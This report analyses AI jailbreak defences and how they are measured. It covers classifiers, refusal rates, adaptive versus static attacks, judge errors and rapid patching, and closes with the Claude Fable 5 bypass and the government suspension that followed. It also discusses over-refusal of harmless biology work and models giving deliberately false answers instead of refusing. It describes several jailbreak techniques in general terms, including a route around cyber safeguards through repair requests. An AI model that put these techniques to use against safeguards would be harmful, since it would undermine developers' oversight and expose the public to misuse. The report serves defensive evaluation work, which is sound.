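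A developer can narrow the margin later, and the written rules make this easier. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for Fable 5's biology classifier with advice from a range of experts, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses. It then retrained the classifier on newly generated data and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design do not, so professional biologists still can't use Fable 5 for much of their work. Narrowing the margin can also weaken resistance to jailbreaks, but Anthropic gave no figure for that effect.

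### What Astra's 91.5% leaves out

Refusal training changes the model itself, which still has abilities that attackers exploit, such as playing roles and continuing patterns. OpenAI keeps its models' training to refuse dangerous biological requests separate from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same attacks.

OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests measure this layer. According to OpenAI, Astra's refusal rate was 91.5% (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%) and Sol's was 59% (53.9% to 64.1%), so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, Astra's figure is easy to misread.

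Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests in a test of the model alone, without classifiers, monitoring or account controls. An attacker using the real product would also have to get past those safeguards, so 8.5% is not the share of attacks that would succeed against the version customers use.

The test also used static attacks. Automated attackers, including GPT-Red, wrote a fixed set of prompts designed to break GPT models, and OpenAI ran the same prompts on each model. The 91.5% figure therefore does not cover adaptive attacks, which OpenAI tested separately.

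The comparison with Sol is somewhat unfair because the prompts came from a search for weaknesses in Sol's generation of models. The effect is clearest in biology, where Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk prompts and Astra refused 97.3%. Sol obviously refuses a larger share of dangerous biology questions in normal use, and a similar search against Astra would produce prompts that Astra refused less often.

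OpenAI took a sensible precaution against rewarding memorisation by taking half the prompts from an attacker whose work it had not used in training. However, the published figure combines both halves. Astra could have refused 98% of the familiar attacker's prompts and 85% of the unfamiliar one's, and the average would still be 91.5%. Separate figures would show much better whether the training had generalised.

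A refusal rate also doesn't show how many harmless requests a model blocks. SecureBio tested biological requests with Astra's safeguards in place and found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. But it also blocked 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. OpenAI notes that some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model that refused 87.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, may similarly reflect a broader tendency to refuse.

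### Looking beyond a single request

Account controls let a developer consider a user's history, whereas refusals and classifiers mostly judge one conversation at a time. When an account reaches a certain risk level, OpenAI's systems may refer it for closer automated review and sometimes for human review. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, restrict what it can do, or ban it. Astra also has a stricter refusal setting for high-risk accounts, under which it refuses most of the dual-use security work it normally allows.

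Access programmes loosen the safeguards for people the developer trusts. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks that involved writing code to prove a vulnerability was exploitable. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. This serves professionals better than loosening the safeguards for everyone. But it also gives attackers a reason to steal professionals' accounts, and OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes compromised trusted users.

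OpenAI rightly calls account enforcement "a coarse tool". A ban stops a user's harmless work as well as the harmful work. A banned attacker may open another account, and a business customer's single account may serve thousands of people. OpenAI lets these customers attach an identifier to each end user's requests, so it can act against one person without cutting off the rest.

Monitoring across many requests can catch a harmful project that an attacker has split between conversations. It usually detects the attack too late to block the first harmful answer, but it can stop the attacker from continuing and give the blue team a new attack to study. In 2025, Anthropic said it paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of new jailbreaks.

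This layer became more important in 2026, when UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated method that defeated the strongest classifier systems then in use. The institute doubts that better classifiers alone would stop it. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests, and layered defences with no single point of failure, especially one that an attacker can optimise against directly. Its test accounts were exempt from bans, but it thinks an ordinary account would probably have been banned after repeated flags. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed specific countermeasures.

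The advice is sound, but monitoring works only if the developer can tell which requests belong together. An attacker who uses many accounts makes that harder, and so can the product's design. Product design caused this problem for OpenAI in a related system that monitors Astra for unauthorised actions. Some API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the system can check each one but can't link them into a complete record or automatically pause the conversation.

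## What a test result can and cannot show

Blue teams usually use the attack success rate to measure how much they have improved their safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares 54 models by how often their safeguards break within one attempt. As of early December 2026, the rate for OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4% for attempts to get help with chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. Attackers rarely stop after one attempt, so rates this low don't show how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

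### What repeated attempts add up to

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p) is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k attempts fail. At p = 1.4%, an attacker has a 13% chance of success with 10 attempts, 51% with 50 and 76% with 100. At p = 2.9%, 100 attempts give a 95% chance.

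If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which drops below 5% once p is greater than about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If all 3,000 of a red team's attempts fail, the team can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 0.1%. But a rate just under 0.1% would still allow nearly a thousand successes in a million attempts after release.

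Attempts don't all have the same probability p of success. In Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts worked. Only 1,179 of the participants ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others may have given up early, but a few skilled people probably had a much better chance than 2.8% on each attempt, and most people had a much worse one.

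Attacks also differ in how often they work, which an average success rate doesn't show. Two models can both have an average of 1.4%, one because every attack works 1.4% of the time, and the other because 1.4% of attacks always work and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one attack at random and repeats it 100 times has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once against the first model, but only a 1.4% chance against the second.

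Both formulas fail more seriously when attackers learn. Someone who studies each refusal and revises the attack may have a far better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. The rule of three also covers only the kinds of attack that the testers sampled. If 3,000 readers ask the library's chatbot in plain English who the murderer is, and it refuses them all, the result is almost no evidence of how it would respond to a reader who asks in code. Another 30,000 refusals of plain requests would lower the upper bound to about 0.01%, but the library would learn nothing more about coded requests.

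### Forecasting failures after release

A developer may test a model on thousands of requests and then receive billions after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to account for this difference in scale by estimating each request's probability of producing a harmful answer. Most of these probabilities are tiny but not zero, so a test that samples each request once will usually record only refusals. The paper examines how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases.

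They found that the growth often follows a power law, which can be written as:

−log p(n) ≈ C × n^(−β)

Here, only one request in n has a probability of p(n) or higher. Jones and colleagues find the constants C and β by fitting a straight line to the ten most dangerous requests in the test, with log n on one axis and −log(−log p) on the other. They then extend the line to larger numbers of requests. The method draws on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate how high a once-in-a-century flood will be.

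Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has at least a 0.0001% chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.01% chance. The negative logarithm has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, the forecast is:

| Number of requests, n | Probability reached by one request in n |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
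| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A developer who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen no failures. The forecast predicts that a much larger set of similar requests would include some that cause failures fairly often.

The researchers tested this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, the predicted probability for the most dangerous request was within a factor of ten of the true one 86% of the time. Across all their settings, including tests of only 100 requests, it was that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

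An estimate with a tenfold margin of error is rough, but it is more useful than reporting only that nothing went wrong. Most of these results concern the probability that a model produces one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers and searched them for a telltale keyword, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

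The forecast can't predict a new class of attack, because Jones and colleagues assume that requests after release resemble those in the test. They say that they studied attackers who don't adapt. If a developer in 2023 had fitted this curve to thousands of short prompts, it would have learned how often the worst short prompts worked. It would have had no data on prompts with 256 examples of bad behaviour, and extending the curve wouldn't have shown how often those worked.

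### Why GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and failed another

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, ran the same static attacks on flagship models from four developers. Its researchers assembled 67 techniques, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They combined these into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any one of five areas: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber.

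| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The results for Grok and Gemini are damning because anyone with similar tools could repeat them cheaply. The exact prices are less certain. The $58 figure for Grok is an average over 63 jailbreaks, many of which may be near-copies. When Timm and colleagues allowed for duplicates and for the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable, their estimates rose to between $102 and $206 for Grok and between $307 and $581 for Gemini, depending on the area. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), suggests that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every area, but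 according to the full report, none of the attacks on Grok 4.5 was universal in biology.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Sol. It estimates, by the rule of three, that an attacker using its method would have to spend more than about $14,200 to find one, if one exists. Timm and colleagues give the same figure for Grok and Gemini in biology, where the search also found none. The figure therefore reflects how much searching FAR.AI did, and would be the same for a slightly resistant model and an unbreakable one if the search failed on both.

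Shortly before this test, AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks of Sol in every round of its testing, often within hours. A few hours of an expert's time would probably cost much less than $14,200. Both results can be true because AISI's experts could see how the safeguards responded and revise their attacks, whereas FAR.AI sent prepared prompts through an ordinary chat interface. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target, including AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. They also tested Sol after OpenAI had worked on blocking the jailbreaks that AISI had reported.

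FAR.AI's test is most useful for catching weak safeguards, because a model that fails it can be broken with techniques that other developers already stop. Passing shows only that the model resists those techniques and a sample of their combinations, and Timm and colleagues state that this doesn't make it secure.

### How much adaptation adds

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows the difference between static and adaptive attacks on the same models. It used several families of automated attack to test Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests. The study first appeared in June 2026, and a later revision added Claude Fable 5.1. The static family disguised requests with codes, templates and similar tricks. In the most effective adaptive family, an attacking model tried several versions of a prompt and developed the promising ones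 further. A third family reworded each request once to make it more persuasive, without seeing how the target responded.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

A developer who had tested Fable 5 only with the static disguises would have underestimated its failure rate under adaptive search by a factor of more than 100. About half of the successful searches against Fable 5 worked at the first step.

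The persuasive rewordings don't adapt to the target, so FAR.AI would class them as static, yet against Fable 5.1 they worked almost as well as the full search. A low success rate for "static attacks" may only mean that the testers chose old ones. Part of the increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 may come from the newer attacking model Franco used for the later round.

The 5% success rate against Fable 5 is consistent with the model's clean result on FAR.AI's leaderboard, because Franco's list covers a much wider range of harms, including insults and misinformation, and the rate is based on single answers instead of universal jailbreaks. In cybersecurity, where Anthropic had put much of its effort, the adaptive search succeeded against Fable 5 only 0.6% of the time.

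Franco also found that Fable 5 returned no text for 44% of the attempts in the two families that all three models faced. When these empty responses are excluded, the adaptive search broke Fable 5 about as often as Opus 4.8 (9.7% and 10.1%). Franco concludes, correctly, that Fable 5's advantage under adaptive search came largely from declining to engage. But a safeguard is meant to block attacks, so the empty responses would be a weakness only if Fable 5 also gave them to too many harmless requests, which this study didn't measure.

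*Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026 by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduces an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. Refusals count for more, but a model can't get the top score by refusing everything. Four of the five component tests are public, and the fifth checks whether a model still refuses harmful requests when common attack techniques are used. The company plans to add more sophisticated attacks. For now, a good score is evidence that a model refuses sensibly in everyday use, but it is little evidence of how the model would respond to a determined attacker.

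### When two success rates can be compared

The published figures count very different things:

| Source | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | Prepared attacks that work on at least 75% of the requests in one area |
| Franco | Harmful requests answered, where one "attempt" may be a whole search |
| Gray Swan, benchmarks | Chance of a break within one attempt, which may last several turns |
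| Gray Swan, November contest | Share of participants' messages that break a model |
| Artificial Analysis | A combined score for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones |

Models can't be ranked by comparing numbers from different rows. In the November contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and comparing those two rates is reasonable because the same crowd attacked both models under the same rules. Comparing Terra's 0.3% with GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% on chemical weapons, which comes from a different row, would be meaningless.

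Even within a single paper, researchers sometimes compare success rates that were measured differently. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 model and an older method had 31%. The new method got 392 tries at each harmful request and was counted as successful if any of them worked, while the older method got only one try. With 392 tries, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so repetition could account for much of the new method's lead.

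Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition without a jailbreak. They sent another set of requests to a smaller Llama 2 model, set the randomness of its answers high, and took 50 answers to each request. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same requests, though with a slightly different judge. These models date from 2023, but a success rate is still hard to interpret without knowing how many tries the testers allowed.

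The choice of requests can also make a result misleading. That second set was supposed to contain 160 requests that violated AI companies' policies, but one of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers such a question loses safety points even though it did nothing wrong.

### Errors in judging success

Someone also has to decide whether each attack worked, and testers usually leave this to another AI model. Chouldechova and colleagues show how its errors affect the result:

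measured rate = t × (true rate) + f × (1 − true rate)

Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems. On the first, the judge recognises 90% of successes and mistakes 30% of failures for successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it recognises 76% of successes and mistakes 16% of failures for successes, so the measured rate is 46%. The second system looks much safer, even though attacks succeed equally often on both and the judge is right 80% of the time on each.

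False alarms matter most when real successes are rare, as they are for the best-defended models. FAR.AI's team checked its automated judge against human labels on 600 responses. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. With those error rates, if attacks truly worked 0.5% of the time, the measured success rate would be about 2.7%, and six out of seven apparent successes would be mistakes. Gray Swan's 1.4% success rate for attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra is informative only if its judging has a false-alarm rate far below 2.3%.

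FAR.AI's 75% threshold protects against scattered false alarms but makes missed successes a bigger problem. In biology, the judge missed a third of the successes. If it missed a third for every attack, a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% and fall short of the threshold. The errors can't be that even, because FAR.AI used the same method to find ten universal biology jailbreaks of the earlier Grok 4.3. Still, the finding that Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology deserves less confidence than the finding that it had dozens elsewhere. Timm and colleagues argue that the errors don't change the ranking of the models, which seems right because the gaps are large.

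Franco tried to reduce such errors by having five AI models from different companies judge each apparent success, and counting it only if at least four confirmed it. The most lenient judge confirmed 66.5% of the cases and the strictest 20%. With the four-vote rule, Fable 5.1 was less robust than Opus 4.8, but if two votes had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have scored slightly worse. Fable 5 was the most robust under every rule.

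A harmful-looking answer may be wrong. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a judge that splits an answer into steps, checks each step by searching the web, and checks whether the steps are in a workable order. Among sampled answers that four public benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks, the judge rejected 22% from one benchmark, 35% from another, 51% from a third and none from the fourth.

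These are disagreements with the old labels, and nobody has confirmed that the new judge was right each time. The samples were small, at 49 to 77 answers each. In another test, Wu and colleagues used 154 answers in which models gave deliberately false information instead of refusing. Five existing judging methods accepted between 57% and 96% of these as successful jailbreaks. The new method did better but still accepted 42%.

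Checking the accuracy of a model's answers makes sense for measuring how much an attacker gains. On the most dangerous subjects, however, a developer wants the model to refuse outright, and even a wrong answer shows that it failed to refuse. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and offer their method as an addition to the usual tests. Developers also can't rely on a jailbreak making the model's answers inaccurate, since OpenAI's best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol hardly impaired the model.

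### Measuring the attacker's effort

Testers can avoid some of these problems by measuring how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The attackers can adapt, and the result doesn't depend on how many hopeless attempts they made.

AISI has broken every system it has tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies compares two models released six months apart. The team broke the first in about 10 minutes, using a public attack it already knew, but needed more than seven hours to break the second. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in classifiers and extra training, since more capable models were generally only slightly harder to break.

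The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on what the attacker wants. For one model, AISI needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. So a system card can report strong safeguards on the same day that people post embarrassing jailbreaks online, because the company and the people posting may have tested different safeguards in the same product. Times also differed among the latest models from different companies, with some taking about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

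Later jailbreak times don't continue the upward trend. AISI took six hours to develop its universal cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and those of GPT-5.6 often took only hours. Safeguards may still be improving. These times are for cyber safeguards, which may be weaker than biological ones, and AISI's own methods have improved. Davies expected attackers to keep up with defenders. If both become twice as good, the time AISI needs may hardly change, even though the task has become much harder for an amateur.

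Time is a rough metric, as Davies says. One lucky idea can cut a week's work to an afternoon, and a team that has already broken five similar systems starts with an advantage. A more reliable study would give several teams of known skill the same access to the same version of a system and report the range of times, including those of teams that gave up. Anthropic came closer to this when it reported how many hours red-teamers had needed to break its old and new classifier designs.

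Even a good estimate of the hours needed to find a universal jailbreak applies only to the first person to do so. Once someone posts the jailbreak online, the next attacker needs minutes. The estimate is therefore most reassuring when the developer can also detect the attack and block it before it spreads.

### Is red-teaming "security theater"?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) criticised AI red-teaming as security theater, meaning precautions that make people feel safer without protecting them much. The paper reviewed 104 research papers and six exercises, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2. The aims of the exercises were often vague. Only half of the organisers published examples of their findings, and there was no common standard for what to report. Crowdworkers with little time tended to attack wherever success was easy. Every exercise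 found harmful behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model.

Feffer and colleagues objected to using red-teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' concerns, but they didn't dismiss it altogether. They also acknowledged that companies might do more in private than they disclosed.

OpenAI's releases of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 support the criticism that red-team results don't change whether a developer releases a model. The developer cites the result if the red team finds nothing, or blocks any jailbreak it finds and cites the repair, and releases the model in either case. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before AISI could check the repairs, and GPT-5.6 while AISI expected to find more jailbreaks like those it had reported. Even when a red team finds nothing, the result doesn't show how dangerous untried methods could be. Yet the public hears about thousands of hours of expert testing,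 which sounds like proof of safety.

Red teams exist mainly to find working attacks, and proving that an attack works doesn't require statistics. One verified jailbreak proves that the safeguards have a hole, however the testers found it, and the blue team can start repairing it that day. Chouldechova and colleagues are very critical of success rates, but they exempt red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof". Feffer and colleagues found that in all six cases, red-teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

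Some evidence also suggests that the repairs together make models harder to break. Fable 5 and Sol, which withstood FAR.AI's attacks, came from developers that had spent more than a year testing and improving layered defences. Four models are too few to prove that the testing made the difference, but testing that had no effect would be unlikely to leave some models so much harder to break than others. Work on safeguards has also occasionally slowed a launch, including parts of GPT-6 Astra's release.

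The reply is a good defence of red-teaming as a way to improve safeguards, but a much weaker defence of it as a reason to trust a release. Majumdar and colleagues, who favour the practice, call it "only a small part of a more complete set of tools". Feffer and colleagues suggest questions that organisers should answer before an exercise begins, including how much risk is acceptable and what would count as success. A developer that published its answers in advance, and said what result would delay the launch, would be much harder to accuse of theater.

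## Testing before release compared with patching afterwards

No developer can prove that its safeguards will stop every attack, so besides testing them, it needs a way to fix them after release. Testing before release means finding and fixing flaws while only the developer and its chosen testers can reach the model. Patching afterwards means monitoring how people use the model, taking reports from outsiders, and changing the safeguards when someone finds a new attack. Frontier developers do both, but they have to decide how much testing to do before launch and how much they can safely fix later.

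| | Testing before release | Patching afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds the flaw first | People working for or with the developer | Anyone, including criminals who keep it secret |
| How long people are exposed | Not at all, if the repair works | From the first misuse until the repair works |
| Evidence available | Simulated attacks, with full records | Real attacks, if the developer notices them |
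| How general the repair is | Can include retraining the model or redesigning its safeguards | Often narrow at first, because attacks are already under way |
| What it costs | Testers, computing and a later launch | Harm before the repair, constant monitoring and disruption for customers |

A developer that finds a flaw before launch can take longer to repair it. After launch, attackers can exploit the flaw while the developer works on a fix, and any change affects customers who rely on the product. Repairs made before release can still be narrow, as OpenAI's fixes for GPT-5.6 showed.

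### How harm grows with time

Suppose attackers are already using a flaw in a released model. A simple estimate of the damage is:

expected harm = h × (D + R)

h is the average harm per day while the flaw stays open. D is the number of days before the developer detects the misuse, and R is the number of days it then needs for a working repair. In this invented example, h is $10,000, D is 20 and R is 5.

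| Change | Days open | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | $250,000 |
| Repair takes 1 day instead of 5 | 21 | $210,000 |
| Detection takes 4 days instead of 20 | 9 | $90,000 |
| Testing catches half of such flaws before release | 25 for each flaw missed | $125,000 on average |

The faster repair saves little here because the developer spends most of the 25 days unaware of the attack. A narrow repair can also lead to more harm than a slower, broader one. If attackers get around the narrow repair twice, and the developer takes as long to detect and repair each new version, the flaw stays open for 75 days and the harm reaches $750,000. A broader repair that took 15 days but stopped all three versions would limit the harm to $350,000.

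The formula assumes constant harm per day, but jailbreaks can spread. If use of this one doubled every five days, the last four of the 25 days would account for about 44% of the total harm instead of 16%. Patching quickly is therefore worth much more when a jailbreak is spreading.

### The case for testing first

Patching a model after release can't undo some harms. If a jailbroken model helps someone release a pathogen, fixing the model the next morning doesn't help the people already infected. Suppose each day a flaw stays open carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster. If repair starts after 20 days and takes five more, the total risk is about 2.5%. Cutting the repair time to one day lowers it only to about 2.1%, while closing the flaw before launch removes this source of risk.

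Testing can also let developers defend against an entire class of attacks before anyone has used it. For example, a developer that tested many-shot jailbreaking with longer prompts before extending its context window could have added a defence before any customer could send a long enough prompt.

Once attackers have the product, they can also test each repair. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes a contest between AI agents over flaws in ordinary software. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one of those rounds, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and found another way in.

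Those rounds came from continuing contests, so they aren't 117 independent trials. The attacker could read the repaired code, whereas someone attacking a commercial chatbot can't normally inspect its classifiers. Safeguard repairs would probably fail less often than this result suggests, but it is a good reason to doubt a repair that the developer has tested only against the original attack.

### The case for repairing quickly

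No test covers everything, and a developer that waited for perfect safeguards would never release a model. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) pointed out that attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release, and feared that language models would follow image recognition, where a decade of work on resisting attacks had brought little progress. They proposed that developers put more effort into spotting new jailbreaks and blocking similar ones quickly.

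Real use also reveals problems that testers didn't think of. Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company that sells a guardrail for AI products, learns of some gaps from its customers. For example, a bank might notice that the guardrail lets through requests for help with gambling. These requests don't look like attacks, so a red team searching for disguised attacks could easily overlook them.

Peng and colleagues tested their proposal on three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each with a classifier screening its inputs. They chose six kinds of jailbreak, including many-shot jailbreaking, and gave the defender as few as one successful example of each. Another AI model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each kind, aimed at different harmful goals. The researchers called this step "proliferation" and used the imitations in five repair methods.

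The best method was to train the input classifier further on the imitations and on harmless requests. With one example of each kind of jailbreak, this cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% for the same kinds of attack and 93.6% for altered versions that the defender hadn't seen. If half of all attacks had worked before, 0.2% and 3.2% would still work. The researchers adjusted the classifier's threshold to avoid raising its refusal rate, and in their tests it refused only slightly more harmless requests.

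This result depended on the imitations. When the researchers trained the classifier only on the original examples, attacks of both sorts still succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% when they used all the imitations. In another method, an AI model wrote text-matching rules to filter out the attacks. These rules worked well on the original kinds of attack but much less well on the altered ones, the usual weakness of narrow fixes.

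The experiment measured how well a defence adapts to an attack that someone has already noticed. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could identify successful jailbreaks afterwards, so the experiment gives little information about D, the detection time. They warned that attackers who knew how the repair worked might design new attacks around it, and accepted that fast repair may not be enough where a single harmful answer can cause substantial damage. Fast repair suits attacks that need a long series of exchanges, because the developer has a chance to step in.

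Later work has made repairs faster and brought them into real products. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that reached its best performance against new jailbreaks after a median of two training updates, compared with four for an older guardrail trained the same way. After the updates, AdaptiveGuard still did well on familiar prompts. But these updates are steps in a computation, so their number doesn't show how long a company would take to find the attack, check the repair and release it.

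Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, give times from a working product. Their system has updated Sangfor's guardrail since April 2026. When the blue team confirms a new threat, AI agents write roughly 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, then check them and retrain the guardrail. If the threat is a new harmful subject, all the harmless examples are about that subject, so the guardrail doesn't learn to block every mention of it.

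The system adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, while the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without people having to take over. These results are impressive, but some of the researchers work for Sangfor and were assessing their own company's product. The blue team also needs at least 30 examples of a new threat before a round can start, so someone still has to notice the threat first.

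Attackers can still find ways past safeguards that are updated faster, and a developer that stops updating can fall behind quickly. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a guardrail trained against an attacker that kept developing new strategies. On average, it recognised 95.0% of unsafe material across nine benchmarks, compared with 89.6% for a guardrail trained on a fixed set of attacks. But once the attacker had 150 strategies, it succeeded 84% of the time against an earlier guardrail from when it had only 50.

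### Claude Fable 5, from launch to return

In June 2026, after months of preparation, Claude Fable 5 went through a public launch, a reported bypass, a government order and a repair. The case is unusually well documented, though the people involved disagree about some of the most important facts.

In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards. Before release, red teams also spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards and a bug bounty ran for more than 1,000 hours, but nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had refused every harmful cyber request from one outside partner, even when the partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques.

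The one warning sign came in a brief first round of testing, when AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's documentation for the model, cited in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Washington think tank CNAS, AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, then extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

Anthropic also planned to fix problems after release. It thought it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aimed to make any that remained so slow and costly that it could stop them before attackers used them widely. To investigate new attacks, it began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including that of business customers.

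Fable 5 went on general release on Tuesday, 9 June. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 of the bug-bounty company 0DIN's existing jailbreaks worked on the first day, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The safeguards had clearly improved, but they still did not stop every attack known before release.

On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. The officials tried for hours on Friday to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without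 explaining the threat.

The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the US government had never used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

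On 26 June, the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw the letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for current and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement.

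### How serious the bypass was

The technique worked because a model has to find a program's flaws before it can repair them, and an attacker can use the same knowledge. The safeguards blocked open requests to find flaws but allowed ordinary repair work that revealed the same information.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and argued that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but said the process should be transparent and based on technical facts.

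David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's side in a post on X. He said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, so the government reluctantly imposed the controls. Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026).

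The government had some reason for caution. Anthropic had held back its first Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability, and Fable 5 depended on safeguards to keep similar abilities from the public. Officials had to decide quickly whether to trust a company that would lose money by withdrawing its product. Citing an unnamed source, Albergotti (2026) also reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

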